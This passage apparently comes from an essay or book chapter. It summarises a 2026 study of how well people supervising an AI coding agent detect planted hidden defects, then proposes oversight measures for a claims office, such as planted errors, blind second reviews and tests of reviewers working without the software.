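*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of planted errors in desk work. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each supervised an AI agent through six short tasks, such as working out what members owed after charges and refunds. The agent wrote the code, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it or question the agent before handing it over. In every task the code also had to pass automatic checks, and the researchers told participants that these covered only basic functions.

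In two of each participant's six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and in the remaining two, it passed the checks despite a hidden defect. The hidden defect in the billing task, for instance, was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could find this by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the balance wasn't zero.

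The participants resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had found the defect. After the first three tasks they saw how their solutions had done, but their confidence in the next three was no better a guide to whether they had found the defect.

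Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking went wrong:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Hidden defects | 71 |
| Participant did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Participant checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| The checking produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant resolved it this way | 26 |

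Participants resolved two more defects without going through all these stages. If any extra check counts as a review, the review ratio for these tasks was 92%, while the share of defects resolved was 39%. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't recognize what it meant, like the pilots who looked at the wrong mode.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone to repairing the defect. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they found it (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An office that judged reviewers' effort by the share of time they spent typing would have rated the successful reviews lower.

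The researchers also used smart glasses to record eye movements and a watch to record heart and breathing measures. Across all participants, those who found a defect moved their eyes somewhat less. But among the 16 people who found one hidden defect and missed the other, these differences disappeared or reversed. The heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish between finding a defect and missing it. An office would therefore learn little from monitoring reviewers' bodies, which would also be intrusive.

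Seeing an obvious defect may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjusting for task difficulty.

Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, which seems right, because the 11 cases came from only six people. The fall to 9% is also odd, because participants resolved 39% of the hidden defects that came before the obvious one in a round. If the failure had merely stopped having an effect, the rate should have returned to about 39%. Chance probably accounts for some of the drop.

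Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners resolved 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, whereas people who often used AI agents did no better than others. The groups of beginners and advanced programmers were small, but the pattern supports Bainbridge's concern about skill. In earlier interviews for the same study, one regular AI user said their coding skills were getting rusty.

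Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to distinguish perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, which the researchers measured by asking them. Behavioural oversight is what people can be seen to do, such as running a test or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they find the error and deal with it. Review ratios and review time measure behavioural oversight, while a manager's assurance that the team is careful is perceived oversight. Planted errors measure effective oversight, at least for the kinds of error the office plants.

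Participants rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they found the defect (4.14 out of 5) than on tasks where they missed it (3.49). This held when the researchers compared a hit and a miss by the same person. But people who generally rated themselves highly were no more thorough than people who gave themselves low ratings. A reviewer's remark that "I rushed this one" may therefore be worth acting on, but comparing self-ratings between reviewers would not show who is more thorough.

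The 39% detection rate shouldn't be applied to other work. Detection ranged from 1 in 12 for one task to 9 in 12 for another, so a different choice of defects could have produced a much higher or lower average. Likewise, an office that plants easy errors in March and hard ones in April will see its detection rate fall even if its reviewers are just as careful. The participants were also in a laboratory, and one said the tasks felt low stakes. But the agent's code was faulty in two tasks out of three, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be in an office where 3% of decisions are wrong.

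### A set of measures for the claims office

The claims office that reviews a targeted 2,000 decisions a month could use four measures alongside its review ratio. The figures assume fifteen minutes for each review and half an hour to build each planted error.

| Measure | Each month | Staff time | What it adds to the review ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 30 known errors in the normal queue | 23 hours | What share of familiar kinds of error reviewers recognise |
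| Blind second review | 150 random claims and 50 overrides | 50 hours | How many real errors remain, of any kind, and how many overrides were wrong |
| Questions for supervisors | One short set, with answers from the records | 4 hours | Whether the people in charge know what the system is doing |
| Work without the software | Five claims for each of 20 reviewers | 25 hours | Whether reviewers can still judge a claim by themselves |

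Someone who isn't accountable for the results should run all four, given what Virginia's reviewers did to their error rate. The office should also report the number of tests with each percentage, since 80% of 300 is much stronger evidence than 80% of 30.

The measures take about 100 hours a month, a fifth of the reviewers' time. The office could have spent those hours on 400 more targeted reviews, which would have caught about 29 errors. Missing those errors harms customers, although the second reviews and the unaided work will find a few others. An office that can't spare the time should at least keep the questions for supervisors, which take the least time of the four measures and are the only direct test of system awareness. If a question about storm refusals had led the office to stop the storm rule one month sooner, it would have prevented 120 wrongful refusals, about as many errors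 as the office would miss by running all four measures for four months.
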